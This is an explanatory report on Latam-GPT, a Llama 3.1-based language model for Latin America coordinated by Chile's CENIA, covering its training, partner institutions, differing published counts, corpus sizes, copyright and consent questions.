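# The CENIA-led consortium behind Latam-GPT: partners, money, work and governance

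## What Latam-GPT and CENIA are

Latam-GPT is a large language model for Latin America and the Caribbean. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), an independent non-profit corporation, coordinates the project, and several dozen universities, libraries, public bodies and companies have contributed to it. The team took Llama 3.1, a model released by the American company Meta, and trained it further on text from the region. President Gabriel Boric of Chile launched Latam-GPT on 10 February 2026, but the model did not become available for download until around 1 June.

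### How a model of this kind works

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every piece of text, called a token, that could come next in a passage, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one, such as a place name in an Indigenous language, may be split into several. *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, warns that meaning and nuance get lost when the tokens fit a language badly.

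Engineers also count training text in tokens. LatamGPT Corpus 1.0, the regional collection behind Latam-GPT, contains about 297 billion tokens. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*, a 2026 outside test of the model by vgaraujov, puts the text at roughly 230 billion words, which works out to about 1.3 tokens per word.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers determined by training. The computer runs the model over real text, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token a little more likely. This first stage of training, by far the largest, is called pretraining. The version of Llama 3.1 that CENIA chose has 70 billion parameters. Meta pretrained it on more than 15 trillion tokens of publicly available online text, according to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces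 Meta's specifications.

The parameter count also determines what hardware a user needs. At the usual precision, each parameter takes up two bytes, so Latam-GPT needs about 140 gigabytes of memory just to load. In the model card, the technical description on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, the team recommends several high-memory GPUs (the processors that train and run large models), which few schools or town councils own.

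The team adapted Llama in two stages. The first, continued pretraining, repeats the procedure above on new text, but it begins from Meta's finished parameters. The regional corpus amounts to about 2 per cent of what Meta used, and the saving in computing is large. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic of a training run at six operations per parameter per token. Florez (2026), in *Latam GPT*, a set of conference slides by the leader of the project's pretraining team, used the rule to compare two routes to a model of this size:

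- Training from scratch on 2 trillion tokens: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10²³ operations.
- Continuing from Llama on 300 billion tokens: 6 × 70 billion × 300 billion, or about 1.26 × 10²³ operations, 15 per cent of the first figure.

The cheaper route carries a known risk called catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it had before as its parameters shift towards the new text. Florez showed that in the team's own trials, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 73 to 63 per cent.

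After pretraining, a model does little except continue text, so it may well respond to a question with another question. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the team trains the model on example requests with suitable answers until it follows instructions and holds a conversation. The model that CENIA released in June 2026 has gone through both stages.

"Open weights" describes the June release of Latam-GPT more exactly than "open source", the term officials and newspapers usually use. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights, or parameters, but Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License still applies, and the model card promised the training corpus only for later. In Hugging Face's *LATAM GPT*, the project describes the model as "built entirely in the region". That may reflect an earlier plan, but it does not fit a model that started from Meta's parameters.

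### What the project is for

The project's backers justify it by pointing to a shortage of Spanish and Portuguese in the data behind large AI models. By their figures, which TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) repeats, Spanish makes up about 4 per cent of that data and Portuguese about 2 per cent. These shares include text from Spain and Portugal, so the Latin American portion is presumably smaller.

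If the 4 per cent held for Llama 3.1, though, Meta would have used some 600 billion tokens of Spanish, about twice the size of the whole regional corpus. The case for Latam-GPT therefore has to rest on what its text is about, which is how Florez argues it. In any language a few words account for most of what people write and most words turn up rarely, a pattern called Zipf's law. Latin American names, institutions and dialect words are among the rare ones in Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, and a model learns little about words that seldom appear in its training data. Florez's remedy is to collect material rich in such words from universities, national libraries and congresses, many of which web crawlers have not yet covered, and to supplement it with synthetic text.

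At the launch, Boric said, as an example, that there is extensive information about the siege of Calais but far less about the siege of Chillán, from Chile's war of independence (De Santos Pascual, *What is Latam-GPT*, Euronews). His science minister, Aldo Valle, said Latin America could lose part of its traditions if it remained "a passive user or recipient" of other people's systems (AFP, *Chile launches Latam-GPT*, Dawn, 2026).

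Alejandro Barros, an industrial engineer at the University of Chile, told AFP that Latam-GPT had "no chance" of competing with the major models on its tiny budget. CENIA does not really dispute this. Álvaro Soto, its director at the time, presented the model as an open platform for local applications rather than a rival to the global systems, according to Marca Chile's *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), a page on the country's official promotion site. But a developer in Lima or Bogotá can also build on a global model, so Latam-GPT still has to compete for developers. Brookings describes a circular problem in which developers will build on Latam-GPT only if users switch, and users will switch only if the resulting tools are better.

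Latam-GPT is a base for others to build on, with no public service that people can open in a browser as they can ChatGPT. De Santos Pascual makes the same point but calls the model "a large database", which is misleading because a language model generates text from its parameters, and can get facts wrong, rather than retrieving stored documents. The model can still chat. Supervised fine-tuning prepared it for conversation, and a company with the right hardware could already add a chat interface.

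Soto suggested hospitals with logistical problems as possible users. Digevo, a Chilean company, planned customer-service programs for airlines and retailers, and its head, Roberto Musso, expected the model to handle regional slang and idioms. CENIA also has an agreement with UNESCO under which Latam-GPT is to help education ministries, according to Digital Watch's *New UNESCO and CENIA agreement targets AI literacy and ethical standards*. In each case someone else has to build the application and, under the model card, is responsible for filters, monitoring and rules of use. In October 2026 TeleSemana was still telling readers not to expect a finished application.

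### CENIA

CENIA came out of Chile's 2021 National Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to RedCLARA's *Collaboration Could Be the Latin American Model for Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Soto by the region's association of academic networks. De Santos Pascual describes it as a private corporation with public funding. In TVN's *Cómo usar la IA de forma virtuosa, es un desafío*, a television interview from December 2025, Soto divided its work into research, technology transfer (getting results into use in companies and public services) and engagement with the wider public. CENIA has two flagship projects, Latam-GPT and the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, a comparison of countries that it produces with the UN's economic commission for the region. The index began with 12 countries and covered 20 in its fourth edition, TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* reported in October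 2026. Both projects depend on CENIA persuading institutions in other countries to supply data.

### Timeline

- 2023: Work began, according to Intelligent CIO LATAM's *LatamGPT*, a trade-magazine feature.
- February 2025: The project was already public. Entrepreneur en Español's *Latam GPT* (2025) described a regional model that Chile's science ministry and CENIA were promoting with support from several other countries.
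- September 2025: This was the month for a first test version, or beta, in Interesante's *Can Latin America Build Its Own ChatGPT?*, which cited the newspaper El País and gave a size of 50 billion parameters. On 1 September AI News' *Latam-GPT* (2025), a repost of an interview in WIRED, still presented the model as under development.
- November 2025: The model remained unfinished. Soto spoke of a system "that we are developing" ahead of a conference in Costa Rica on 11–13 November, and on 25 November Brookings described a team still refining a model of around 50 billion parameters.
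- 10 February 2026: Boric launched Latam-GPT in Santiago.
- 29 May to 1 June 2026: CENIA released the weights. Featherless AI's *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026), the page of a company that hosts models, gives 29 May as the publication date, while vgaraujov goes by the public announcement on 1 June. The team updated the model on 8 June, according to the project's own page, Hugging Face's *LatamGPT*.
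- October 2026: CENIA and Microsoft signed a two-year memorandum of understanding, a framework for cooperation that covers cloud credits, technical help and joint research. TeleSemana reported it on 30 October.
- 2 November 2026: The news agency EFE reported a European–Latin American project worth 3 million euros, in an article that ran as Estrategia & Negocios' *UE y LATAM cooperarán en IA y supercomputación* (2026). Its aims include language models for Latin American Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, which is Latam-GPT's own territory.
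- 16 November 2026: Chile's science ministry announced a memorandum with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as El Mercurio reported in GDA's *En medio de la crisis en Ciencia, Lincolao anuncia acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026).

The OpenAI memorandum covers training for civil servants, AI tools for public services and support for start-ups. It commits neither side to investments or minimum purchases, according to El Mercurio's follow-up, GDA's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026). Neither article mentions Latam-GPT, although the same ministry promoted the model in 2025 under the previous government.

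People outside the team used early versions of Latam-GPT before the weights were released. Brookings reported in November 2025 that several Chilean municipalities were testing it in public health services and in efforts to reduce school dropout. The project also ran a live chat site, Copuchat, for six months and collected about 2,000 questions and answers from Latin American users. Florez's colleagues turned these into a test of regional knowledge, but Florez doesn't say when the site ran. Neither trial shows whether a working version existed by September 2025, when the press had expected the beta.

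The change in size is harder to explain. Meta released Llama 3.1 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, none of which matches the 50 billion that the press was still reporting in late November 2025. Either the team changed its base model late, or journalists kept repeating a figure from an earlier design.

The launch took place in the studios of TVN, Chile's state television network. It opened with a reading of "El grito", a text by the Chilean Nobel laureate Gabriela Mistral, which the outlet TVR interpreted as linking cultural identity and technology. CENIA and the government shared the presentation with the development bank CAF, Amazon's cloud division and the Data Observatory, a Chilean data organisation, according to Access Partnership's *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026). "We're at the table — we're not on the menu," Boric said. IntelliNews'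 *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) described the event as an attempt to rely less on American and Chinese technology. Developers could not yet download anything. Boric had left office by the time the weights were released, and Deslandes refers to him as the former president in *Artificial intelligence*, a June 2026 article for the International Bar Association.

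No published start date settles how long Latam-GPT took to develop. TeleSemana wrote on 30 October 2026 that the model had been in development for two years, which would put the start around October 2024. If work started in 2023, development had taken at least about three years by then. Two years does fit the time from 2023 to the beta that the press had expected in September 2025, and roughly the time to the launch if work began late in 2023, so TeleSemana may have repeated a figure that was right a year earlier. The count may also leave out an initial period of planning and recruiting partners. The article also gives two years as the term of the Microsoft memorandum, which runs to October 2028.

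## The partner institutions and why the counts differ

Published totals for the number of institutions behind Latam-GPT run from 27 to more than 75, and most of them come without names. CENIA's *Memoria Año 2024* (2025), the annual report that the centre prepared in March 2025, is more specific. It lists fourteen organisations with which CENIA had formalised alliances for the project:

- **Chile:** the libraries of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, the Council of Rectors of Chilean Universities (CRUCH), the Chilean Academy of the Language and the science ministry.
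- **Colombia:** the University of the Andes, the Javeriana University and La Salle University.
- **Mexico:** INFOTEC, CentroGeo and INAOE, three public research centres that work on information technology, on geography, and on astrophysics, optics and electronics.
- **Argentina:** FAMAF, the mathematics and computing faculty of the National University of Córdoba, and Fundación Vía Libre, a digital-rights foundation.
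- **Uruguay:** the University of the Republic and Datysoc, a laboratory that studies data and society.

Five of the fourteen institutions are universities or parts of universities, three are research centres and two are civil-society organisations concerned with digital rights. The other four are a library system, an association of universities, a language academy and a ministry. None of the fourteen is a company. Press reports on the coalition usually mention libraries alongside universities, although it includes only one library system.

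CENIA presented these names as a selection and said it was negotiating with others. In the same report it claimed alliances in more than ten countries, but the fourteen partners it listed come from five. A month earlier, AFP had named ten countries: the same five plus Peru, Ecuador, Costa Rica, Spain and the United States.

The list also omits what each institution contributed. The best source on contributions is a case study in ECLAC's *ILIA 2025* (2025), the third edition of the regional index. ECLAC, a UN commission, publishes the index with CENIA, so the case study is close to being the project's own account. It describes substantial work by organisations outside the list of fourteen. Rodrigo Roa, who heads the Data Observatory, said his organisation had processed more than a billion documents and helped design the systems that clean, classify and select the text. Amazon's cloud division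 provided servers and technical help, CAF contributed money, and the University of Tarapacá was building a computing centre for later versions.

Some partners joined after the main work was over. UNESCO's Santiago office signed its agreement with CENIA at the end of February 2026, more than two weeks after the launch, although Digital Watch lists Latam-GPT as an early outcome of that agreement.

### How partners joined

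CENIA started the project in October 2023, according to ECLAC, and recruited its first partners by going "door to door" among its contacts. Datysoc, Vía Libre, the three Mexican centres and CRUCH were among the first to join.

By 2025 the process had become more formal. Alexandra García, who runs data and partnerships for Latam-GPT at CENIA, reported signed agreements with more than 40 institutions and individuals. Another 40 were in progress, and CENIA was already reviewing contracts for 16 of those. A data team filters and anonymises the text partners hand over, and an ethics team is responsible for keeping to the terms agreed with each contributor. ECLAC does not describe what an agreement obliges a partner to deliver.

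CENIA also approached bodies that could give it access to many institutions at once. CRUCH signed its agreement at a plenary session organised by three universities from southern Chile. The stated aim was to unite academic and scientific efforts behind a model that adequately represents Latin America. In 2025, Florez presented the project to the science commission of Peru's Congress, hoping to obtain data from Peruvian institutions. No Peruvian institution is named in CENIA's list or ECLAC's account, so the result is unclear.

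#### Datysoc in Uruguay

Datysoc supplied legal advice. Its head, the lawyer Patricia Díaz, told ECLAC that its core role was "to facilitate contacts and provide guidance", particularly on copyright and the reuse of data for training. The project needed this help because, Díaz explained, most copyright laws in the region have few exceptions that would cover such use, though she said Cuba's does better. One way to reduce the legal risk is to build on openly licensed material, and Díaz gave the example of a database, published the previous November, that was derived from an existing open one.

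Datysoc also works with a network that campaigns for copyright exceptions for education, libraries and research, called the Latin American Alliance for Access to Knowledge. The network's members include Vía Libre, Karisma in Colombia and Derechos Digitales in Chile. Vía Libre is itself a Latam-GPT partner, but CENIA's list includes neither of the other two. A partner count could easily be several higher if it includes the organisations around Datysoc as well as Datysoc itself.

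#### A scholar in the United States

Freddy Vilches, a Chilean professor of Hispanic studies at Lewis & Clark College in Oregon, joined the project through personal contact. According to Lewis & Clark's *Scholar Helps Build a ChatGPT for Latin America*, CENIA first invited him to write an article for its artificial intelligence index. A year later he co-edited the next edition, and when work on Latam-GPT began, the team took him on as a collaborator. He has provided articles and books for training, and he helps curate the data and decide how the system should select information for its answers. Vilches, who is also a composer, thinks CENIA values a view from the humanities and the arts.

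The college mentions no agreement with CENIA. Vilches may be one of the "individuals" in García's total, and collaborators like him may be why AFP's list of countries includes the United States. Neither point is documented, but his case shows that someone can do real work for the project without their employer becoming a formal partner.

### The published counts

The counts varied most in the week of the launch, when the news agency AP reported 30 institutions, IntelliNews more than 60, and TVR 65 formal alliances. The lowest figure had come from Semanario Local, a Chilean local newspaper, in April 2025. The table lists the main counts by date, with a dash where a source gives no figure.

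| Date | Institutions | Countries | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | More than 30 | 10 named | More than 60 experts | AFP |
| April 2025 | 27 | – | More than 60 professionals | Semanario Local |
| September 2025 | 33 strategic partnerships | Data from 20 in Latin America, plus Spain | – | AI News |
| October 2025 | More than 40, including individuals | 12, ten of them Latin American | – | ECLAC |
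| Autumn 2025 | More than 50 | – | – | RedCLARA |
| November 2025 | More than 30 | – | – | Brookings |
| February 2026 | More than 30 | – | 60 specialists | Marca Chile |
| February 2026 | 30 | 7 named besides Chile | – | AP |
| February 2026 | More than 60 | 8 | Nearly 200 specialists | IntelliNews |
| February 2026 | 65 formal alliances | 15 | More than 100 collaborators | TVR |
| 2026 | More than 50 in Latin America | – | – | Florez |
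| June 2026 | More than 75 | Data from 20 | – | Model card |
| October 2026 | About 60 | 15 | – | TeleSemana |

#### Growth

The coalition grew, which explains part of the difference between the counts. The figures that come most directly from CENIA rise from more than 30 in February 2025 to more than 40 that October, 65 at the launch and more than 75 in the model card. García's pipeline was large enough to produce the later numbers. The 16 contracts under review would have raised the total from 40 to about 56, and all 40 prospects would have raised it to about 80. This arithmetic is only suggestive because it assumes that the prospects signed. A dated list of agreements would show whether they did.

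ECLAC says the project reached 40 institutions "in less than a year", which looks doubtful if the year is counted from October 2023. The project would then have had 40 partners by the autumn of 2024, but in February 2025 CENIA was still claiming only "more than 30". ECLAC was presumably counting from a later date, when the team began recruiting in earnest.

#### Old figures

Some later counts are lower than earlier ones, which growth cannot explain. The most likely reason is that journalists and officials reused old press material. In February 2025 CENIA announced more than 30 institutions and more than 60 experts. A year later, on the day of the launch, Marca Chile published almost the same numbers, although the project had told others it had twice as many institutions. Semafor's *Chile leads push for 'Latam-GPT'* (2025) also gave "more than 30" in July 2025. That may still have been accurate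 then, but it was probably out of date when Brookings repeated it in November. The "about 60" in TeleSemana's October 2026 report and the "more than sixty" that vgaraujov gave after the weights came out in June both look like figures left over from the launch.

The 27 in Semanario Local is harder to explain because it appeared two months after the first "more than 30". It may come from an even older document. Or 27 institutions may have signed agreements while more than 30 had expressed "support", the word AFP used in February. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

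#### Different things counted

The sources also count different things. AI News reports 33 partnerships with institutions in Latin America and the Caribbean, while García's figure of more than 40, published about a month later, includes individuals and covers two countries outside Latin America. Both figures could describe the same coalition at roughly the same time.

Florez, citing the project's website, lists more than 50 "partner institutions in Latin America" separately from a group of "strategic collaborating entities", so the figure of 50 leaves out some participants. If that group includes organizations such as CAF and Amazon, adding it and any partners in Spain and the United States might bring the total close to the launch figure of 65, but this is a guess.

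Counts can also differ because one alliance can cover many institutions. CENIA's agreement with CRUCH, an association of many universities, is a single alliance, but a generous count could include each university separately. The model card refers to a "strategic alliance of more than 75 institutions" but doesn't define what qualifies an institution for inclusion. Soto was also vague, telling RedCLARA that the data came from "50 to 100 institutions".

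For most purposes, the 65 formal alliances are the safest figure, since "formal" implies some kind of agreement. The model card's figure of 75 is the team's latest, but it could include institutions that helped without signing anything.

Counts of people also differ. "More than 100 collaborators" and "nearly 200 specialists" date from the same week, and both could be true. TVR says many of the collaborators were volunteers, so neither figure measures paid staff.

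### How many countries take part

The figure of eight countries is probably a misreading. IntelliNews relied on AFP's coverage of the launch. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) named eight countries in its launch story, but introduced them with "including", and Euronews gave the same eight after "such as". It seems that someone mistook these examples for the full list. Latin America Reports wrote that Chile launched the model with "15 other countries", which makes 16. This may be a smaller mistake, since TVR's 15 most likely includes Chile already.

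The 20 countries in the model card are those that the training data covers, rather than those with partner institutions. Even if all 15 countries with partners are in Latin America, at least five of the 20 have no partner institution. The data can still cover them because the team also gathered text from the web, and because a library or university in one country may hold material about another.

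The 15 countries with partners are harder to identify. CENIA's annual report and the lists in AFP and the Buenos Aires Times name eleven between them:

- **With at least one partner named:** Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay.
- **Named only as countries:** Brazil, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Peru, Spain and the United States.

Spain and the United States are presumably the two non-Latin American countries in García's total of twelve. If so, García counted one Latin American country that these lists omit, and by the launch there were four such countries.

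#### Brazil

Brazil joined late. It is missing from AFP's February 2025 list and from the eight countries that Valverde (2025) named a day earlier in *Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power*. Chile and Brazil signed an agreement in April 2025 during a presidential tour. The financial firm Fynsa, in *Latin-accented AI* (2025), said the agreement brought Brazil in as a "key partner", and Intelligent CIO LATAM later placed both countries at the forefront of the project.

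The institutions behind this description are hard to find. CENIA's list of fourteen predates the agreement, so the absence of Brazilian names there proves little. But ECLAC's case study, which appeared more than five months after the signing, names partners in Uruguay, Argentina, Mexico and Chile and none in Brazil. An agreement between governments can help CENIA approach a national library or a university, but that institution still has to agree to release its text. Portuguese is one of the model's three supported languages, and the data does cover Brazil. Some of that material may have come from Brazilian partners, and some from the public web. The evidence for Brazil's political role is much stronger than the evidence that Brazilian institutions took part.

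#### Mexico

Three Mexican institutions, INFOTEC, CentroGeo and INAOE, joined at the beginning through CENIA's contacts, and all three had formal alliances by March 2025. Excluding Chile, Mexico and Colombia have the most named partners, with three each.

ECLAC lists the three centres among the institutions with which data collection began, but it does not say what they provided. Since they are research centres, they may have contributed expertise in handling text as well as the text itself. CENIA's list includes no Mexican library, archive or ministry. Three specialised centres are a narrow base for the second most populous country in Latin America, although some of the unnamed partners may well be Mexican.

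#### Countries with few or no named partners

Eleven of the 20 countries in the model card are not on any of the partner lists above. They are Bolivia, Paraguay and Venezuela in South America; El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Nicaragua and Panama in Central America; and Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Puerto Rico in the Caribbean. Costa Rica is the only Central American country AFP named, and no source identifies the Costa Rican institution.

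Ecuador and Peru are in a slightly better position, as they recur in the lists from 2025 and 2026. Brookings also mentions Peruvian library records, Buenos Aires court decisions and Colombian school textbooks among the training materials. None of these fits the named partners very well, because the Colombian partners are universities and the Argentine ones are a faculty in Córdoba and a rights foundation. Either institutions that CENIA has not named supplied this material, or the team collected it from public sources.

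The coalition's claim to be regional is weakest in the Caribbean. The three Caribbean places in the training data are all Spanish-speaking. Haiti, Jamaica and the other French-, Creole- and English-speaking countries there are missing from both the data and the partner lists. The amount of data also varies among the countries covered, and AI News reported that it is concentrated in the largest ones.

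## How institutions supplied the training text

By the autumn of 2025, partner institutions had given the project about 900 gigabytes of text, nine times its original goal of 100 gigabytes. Alexandra García of CENIA counted roughly 200 billion tokens in it, equivalent to 1.3 million 300-page books. Both figures come from ECLAC's case study, which appeared in English in Soto, Durán and colleagues' *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (2026). The team also gathered web pages and used a language model to generate synthetic text.

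### Why the team collected locally

*How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*, an article on the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site Context, reports that CENIA's engineers asked ChatGPT for "the most recent relevant books and novels from Chile". ChatGPT listed little besides titles by Pablo Neruda, a poet who died in 1973. A single prompt to one chatbot proves little, but it illustrates the kind of gap the team wanted to fill.

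Florez attributes the gap to the rarity of regional words in web crawls, which leaves a model with little training signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the name of a provincial town appears once per billion tokens in Common Crawl and once per ten million tokens in a regional archive. A model would then need to train on 300 billion tokens of the crawl to see the name 300 times, but only 3 billion tokens of the archive. A model can therefore learn things from a small local collection that it would not learn from a far larger crawl.

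Florez told ECLAC that much of the partners' material is not on the public web, and the argument is strongest for that text. It is weaker for court decisions or congressional records that a government already publishes online, because Meta may have trained Llama on some of them.

### From the archive to CENIA

Of the institutions' holdings, articles most often mention the court decisions, library records and school textbooks that Brookings lists. *Una inteligencia artificial que hable nuestro idioma* (2025), an opinion piece in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, used almost the same three examples two months before Brookings did, so the two articles probably draw on one source.

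Each kind of text has a different drawback. In many countries court rulings are not under copyright, but they may name victims and witnesses. Textbooks contain few private names, but an author or publisher usually owns them. Library records, if that means catalogue entries, are only a few lines long, though they are full of the local names and titles that Florez wants.

CENIA asks an institution for text, and the two sides then review and sign a contract. Soto and colleagues report that the team set "clear rules on privacy, ownership, and the use of donated data" with international legal guidance. CENIA does not seem to have published those rules or a sample agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether a library has licensed its text for one model or for every later version, whether it can withdraw the text, or whether CENIA may republish it.

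An institution that signs an agreement with CENIA may not hold the texts itself. CRUCH has an agreement, but its member universities keep the theses and journals in their repositories, and each would presumably have to release its own.

The next two steps, transfer and digitisation, are not publicly documented, including the file formats, who scanned paper documents and who paid for the scanning. The 900 gigabytes may consist mostly of text that partners already held in digital form, since scanning and correcting a million books in under two years would have been a large project in itself.

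It is also unclear what each partner contributed. An equal split of 200 billion tokens among 40 partners would be 5 billion each, or about 32,000 of García's books. The real split must be very uneven, because some partners mainly contributed something other than text, such as Datysoc's legal advice. A few large libraries or repositories could account for most of the total.

### Cleaning and classification

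The data team filters and anonymises the text and sorts documents by country and theme. The ethics team checks for bias, offensive content and duplicates. Researcher Gabriela Arriagada has led a separate working group on the project's ethical standards since June 2025. Rodrigo Roa of the Data Observatory told ECLAC that the processing involved clusters of cloud computers and "hybrid validation", which presumably means both automatic and human checks.

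Duplicates inflate the token count, and a model trained many times on the same passage tends to memorise it. Court decisions are a likely source of duplicates, since judges repeat standard paragraphs and quote earlier rulings at length. The team has not published how it found duplicates or how much it removed.

Anonymisation, which means deleting or altering details that would identify a person, conflicts to some extent with the purpose of the collection. The team wants the names of Latin American writers, politicians and local figures to appear more often, but it has to remove the names of private people. A program that deletes every personal name from a ruling might also delete the names of the judge, the president who signed the law and a street named after a poet. The team has not published its rule for separating public from private names, or any measure of how often the process fails.

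The project's Hugging Face page, LatamGPT, lists one tool that may belong to this stage, a small model called Wayra (55 million parameters) that estimates perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so a garbled scan scores higher than a standard legal notice. Florez's slides propose using perplexity to decide the order in which a model reads its training text. Perplexity could also help find bad scans, but it is unclear whether the team used it for that.

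The model card on Hugging Face lists the themes that the regional data covers, including food, festivals, mythology, plants and animals, politics, sport, economics, education and medicine, but gives no amounts for any country or theme. AI News reported that the data was concentrated in the largest countries as of September 2025, nine months before the model's release. That may have changed as new partners joined.

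### Web text and synthetic text

García counted 4.5 trillion tokens in total, including web text and what she called "collaborative data". Partner text made up about 4 per cent of that. Soto and colleagues contrast Latam-GPT with models that rely on mass scraping of websites and write that the team "took a different approach". That is true of the partner text but not of the whole collection.

One of the web collections is public. LatamGPT's *RedPajama's High Quality Spanish subset* contains 128.9 million documents and takes up 1.2 terabytes. The team made it in four steps:

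1. It took the Spanish part of RedPajama-Data-v2, a public dataset that an American company, Together Computer, had assembled from 84 snapshots of Common Crawl.
2. It had Llama 3.1 70B grade 550,000 sample documents for educational quality.
3. It used those grades to train a smaller and cheaper program, which then gave every document a score from 0 to 5.
4. It kept the documents that scored 2.5 or more.

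This is a sensible way to remove spam and advertising, but it does little for the project's regional aim because the filter selects by language and academic quality. A school site in Madrid passes as easily as one in Medellín, while a football forum in Rosario full of local slang would probably score badly. The documents also come from the same crawls in which Florez finds regional vocabulary rare. The team has not disclosed how much of this set went into LatamGPT Corpus 1.0.

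AP reported at the launch, citing Arriagada, that the team had obtained private data through alliances and used synthetic data for areas with too little material. The amount of synthetic text, the areas it covers and the model that wrote it are not publicly documented. These details matter because a language model asked to write freely about Honduran festivals can only repeat what it has already learned, including mistakes. It does better when it turns a reliable document into questions and answers. CENIA's researchers used that kind of method for their tests of regional knowledge, choosing a text first and then writing questions that the text answered. It is unknown whether they made the synthetic training text in the same way.

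Florez describes a two-part plan for the final mix. The model first trains on a "general blend" of 240 billion tokens, then on 60 billion tokens of high-quality text and questions with answers. Because the plan divides the text by quality and format, it does not show how much of either part came from partners, the web or a language model.

### What the size figures count

Published sizes for the training text differ so much that they cannot all describe the same collection. García's rule for Spanish is four characters per token. An unaccented letter takes one byte of storage and an accented letter two, so a token should take between 4 and 5 bytes. The partner text fits this range, since 900 gigabytes divided by 200 billion tokens is 4.5 bytes per token. The table uses that rate to convert the published sizes into one unit so they can be compared.

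| Published figure | Source | Converted | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 gigabytes, 200 billion tokens | Soto and colleagues | The two agree | Partner text in autumn 2025 |
| More than 8 terabytes | Soto and colleagues, Brookings | About 1.8 trillion tokens | Text from partners and the web |
| 4.5 trillion tokens | Soto and colleagues | About 20 terabytes | Partner, web and "collaborative" text |
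| 1.2 terabytes, 128.9 million documents | LatamGPT | Up to 270 billion tokens | Filtered Spanish web text |
| About 297 billion tokens | Hugging Face | About 1.3 terabytes | LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 |
| 2.6 million documents | Press reports | – | Unclear |

The partners supplied 900 gigabytes, only about a ninth of the 8 terabytes of text, and the rest must have come mainly from the web. Roa's figure of more than a billion processed documents supports this, because 8 terabytes spread over a billion documents is 8 kilobytes each, close to the average of 9 kilobytes in the filtered web set. Journalists repeat the 8-terabyte figure more than any other and usually attribute it to the partners. Brookings wrote that the text came from more than 30 institutions, and Interesante called it "local text".

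The 4.5 trillion tokens are harder to reconcile with the 8 terabytes, although both figures come from the same case study. Eight terabytes would be fewer than 2 bytes per token, which is far too low for Spanish. The 8 terabytes may be an older total that nobody updated as the collection grew.

LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 is much smaller than either. Its 297 billion tokens, at 4 to 5 bytes each, take up 1.2 to 1.5 terabytes, less than a fifth of the 8 terabytes. The 230 billion words in vgaraujov's test are the same corpus, counted in words instead of tokens.

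The count of 2.6 million documents does not fit the total of 297 billion tokens. Together they imply an average of about 114,000 tokens per document, or some 220 pages by García's measure. That is the length of a book, too long an average for a collection that includes court rulings and web pages. The filtered web set has about 50 times as many documents but slightly less text, so the 2.6 million must leave out most of the web material.

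The figure might be a count of partner documents, which would then average 77,000 tokens, or 150 pages. That length is plausible for books and theses but too long for rulings and catalogue entries. Or the figure might cover only a sample that the team had already sorted by country. If the documents in that sample were as short as those in the web set, they would total only about 5 billion tokens.

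The most important number for judging the coalition, the share of LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 that came from partners, is missing. If all 200 billion partner tokens went in unchanged, they would make up two-thirds of the corpus. Cleaning would have lowered that share, and text from partners who joined later would have raised it. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), a research paper that tests models on Latin American culture, says "a significant portion" of the corpus came directly from countries in the region.

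The language balance is also unpublished, including the shares of English and code, which do little to fill the regional gap. That paper lists Spanish, English and Portuguese, while TeleSemana wrote in October 2026 of more than 300 billion tokens in Spanish and Portuguese alone. The paper's list fits the model card, which gives English as a supported language. According to the case study, the training text also includes Python code, because Soto believes that models reason better after training on logically structured material.

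### Copyright

A partner's permission settles the copyright question only if the partner owns the rights. A university library owns its copies of books but seldom the copyright in them, and students often keep the rights in their theses. Publicly owned documents are the simplest case, which may be one reason court decisions and parliamentary records appear so often in descriptions of the project.

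Patricia Díaz of Datysoc, who leads the legal work, told ECLAC that international efforts were under way to find solutions that include fair payment for the use of data. Payment would help authors but raise the costs of a project that depends on donated text.

The team has no agreements with individual sites for web text. Together Computer released its dataset under American jurisdiction and the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows reuse, but a company doesn't acquire the copyright in web pages by assembling them. The project's notice on the LatamGPT subset warns that the law may differ in Latin American countries and gives a CENIA email address for questions and complaints. In practice, a writer in Lima has to discover that a page is in the dataset and then object, whereas partners agree before they hand over anything.

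### Indigenous languages and communities

The sources differ on whether the corpus contains Indigenous languages. Brookings wrote that it does, and discussed the grammar of Quechua, Guaraní and Mapudungun. The case study from the previous month described content in Indigenous languages only as an aim. In June 2026 the model card listed three supported languages, none of them Indigenous, with a warning that performance in any other language was limited. The card also listed "Indigenous peoples" among the themes of the data.

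One of CENIA's sample test questions is which language the Mapuche people speak. A model can learn from Spanish sources that the answer is Mapudungun without being able to read the language. The corpus most likely holds a fair amount of text about peoples such as the Mapuche but little in their languages, though this would need to be checked against the catalogue.

Brookings also wrote that the model draws on a corpus "spanning over 1,500 languages". That figure is very unlikely to describe the regional collection, and may refer to a multilingual web dataset that the team considered or sampled.

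Consent is a separate problem from copyright. Interesante listed Mapuche poetry and Rapa Nui oral tradition among the subjects Latam-GPT was expected to handle well. A story told for generations may have no individual author, and the university that recorded it may hold the only legal rights in the recording. An agreement with that university would satisfy copyright law even if nobody had asked the community. No procedure for asking communities, or for letting them withdraw material, is publicly documented.

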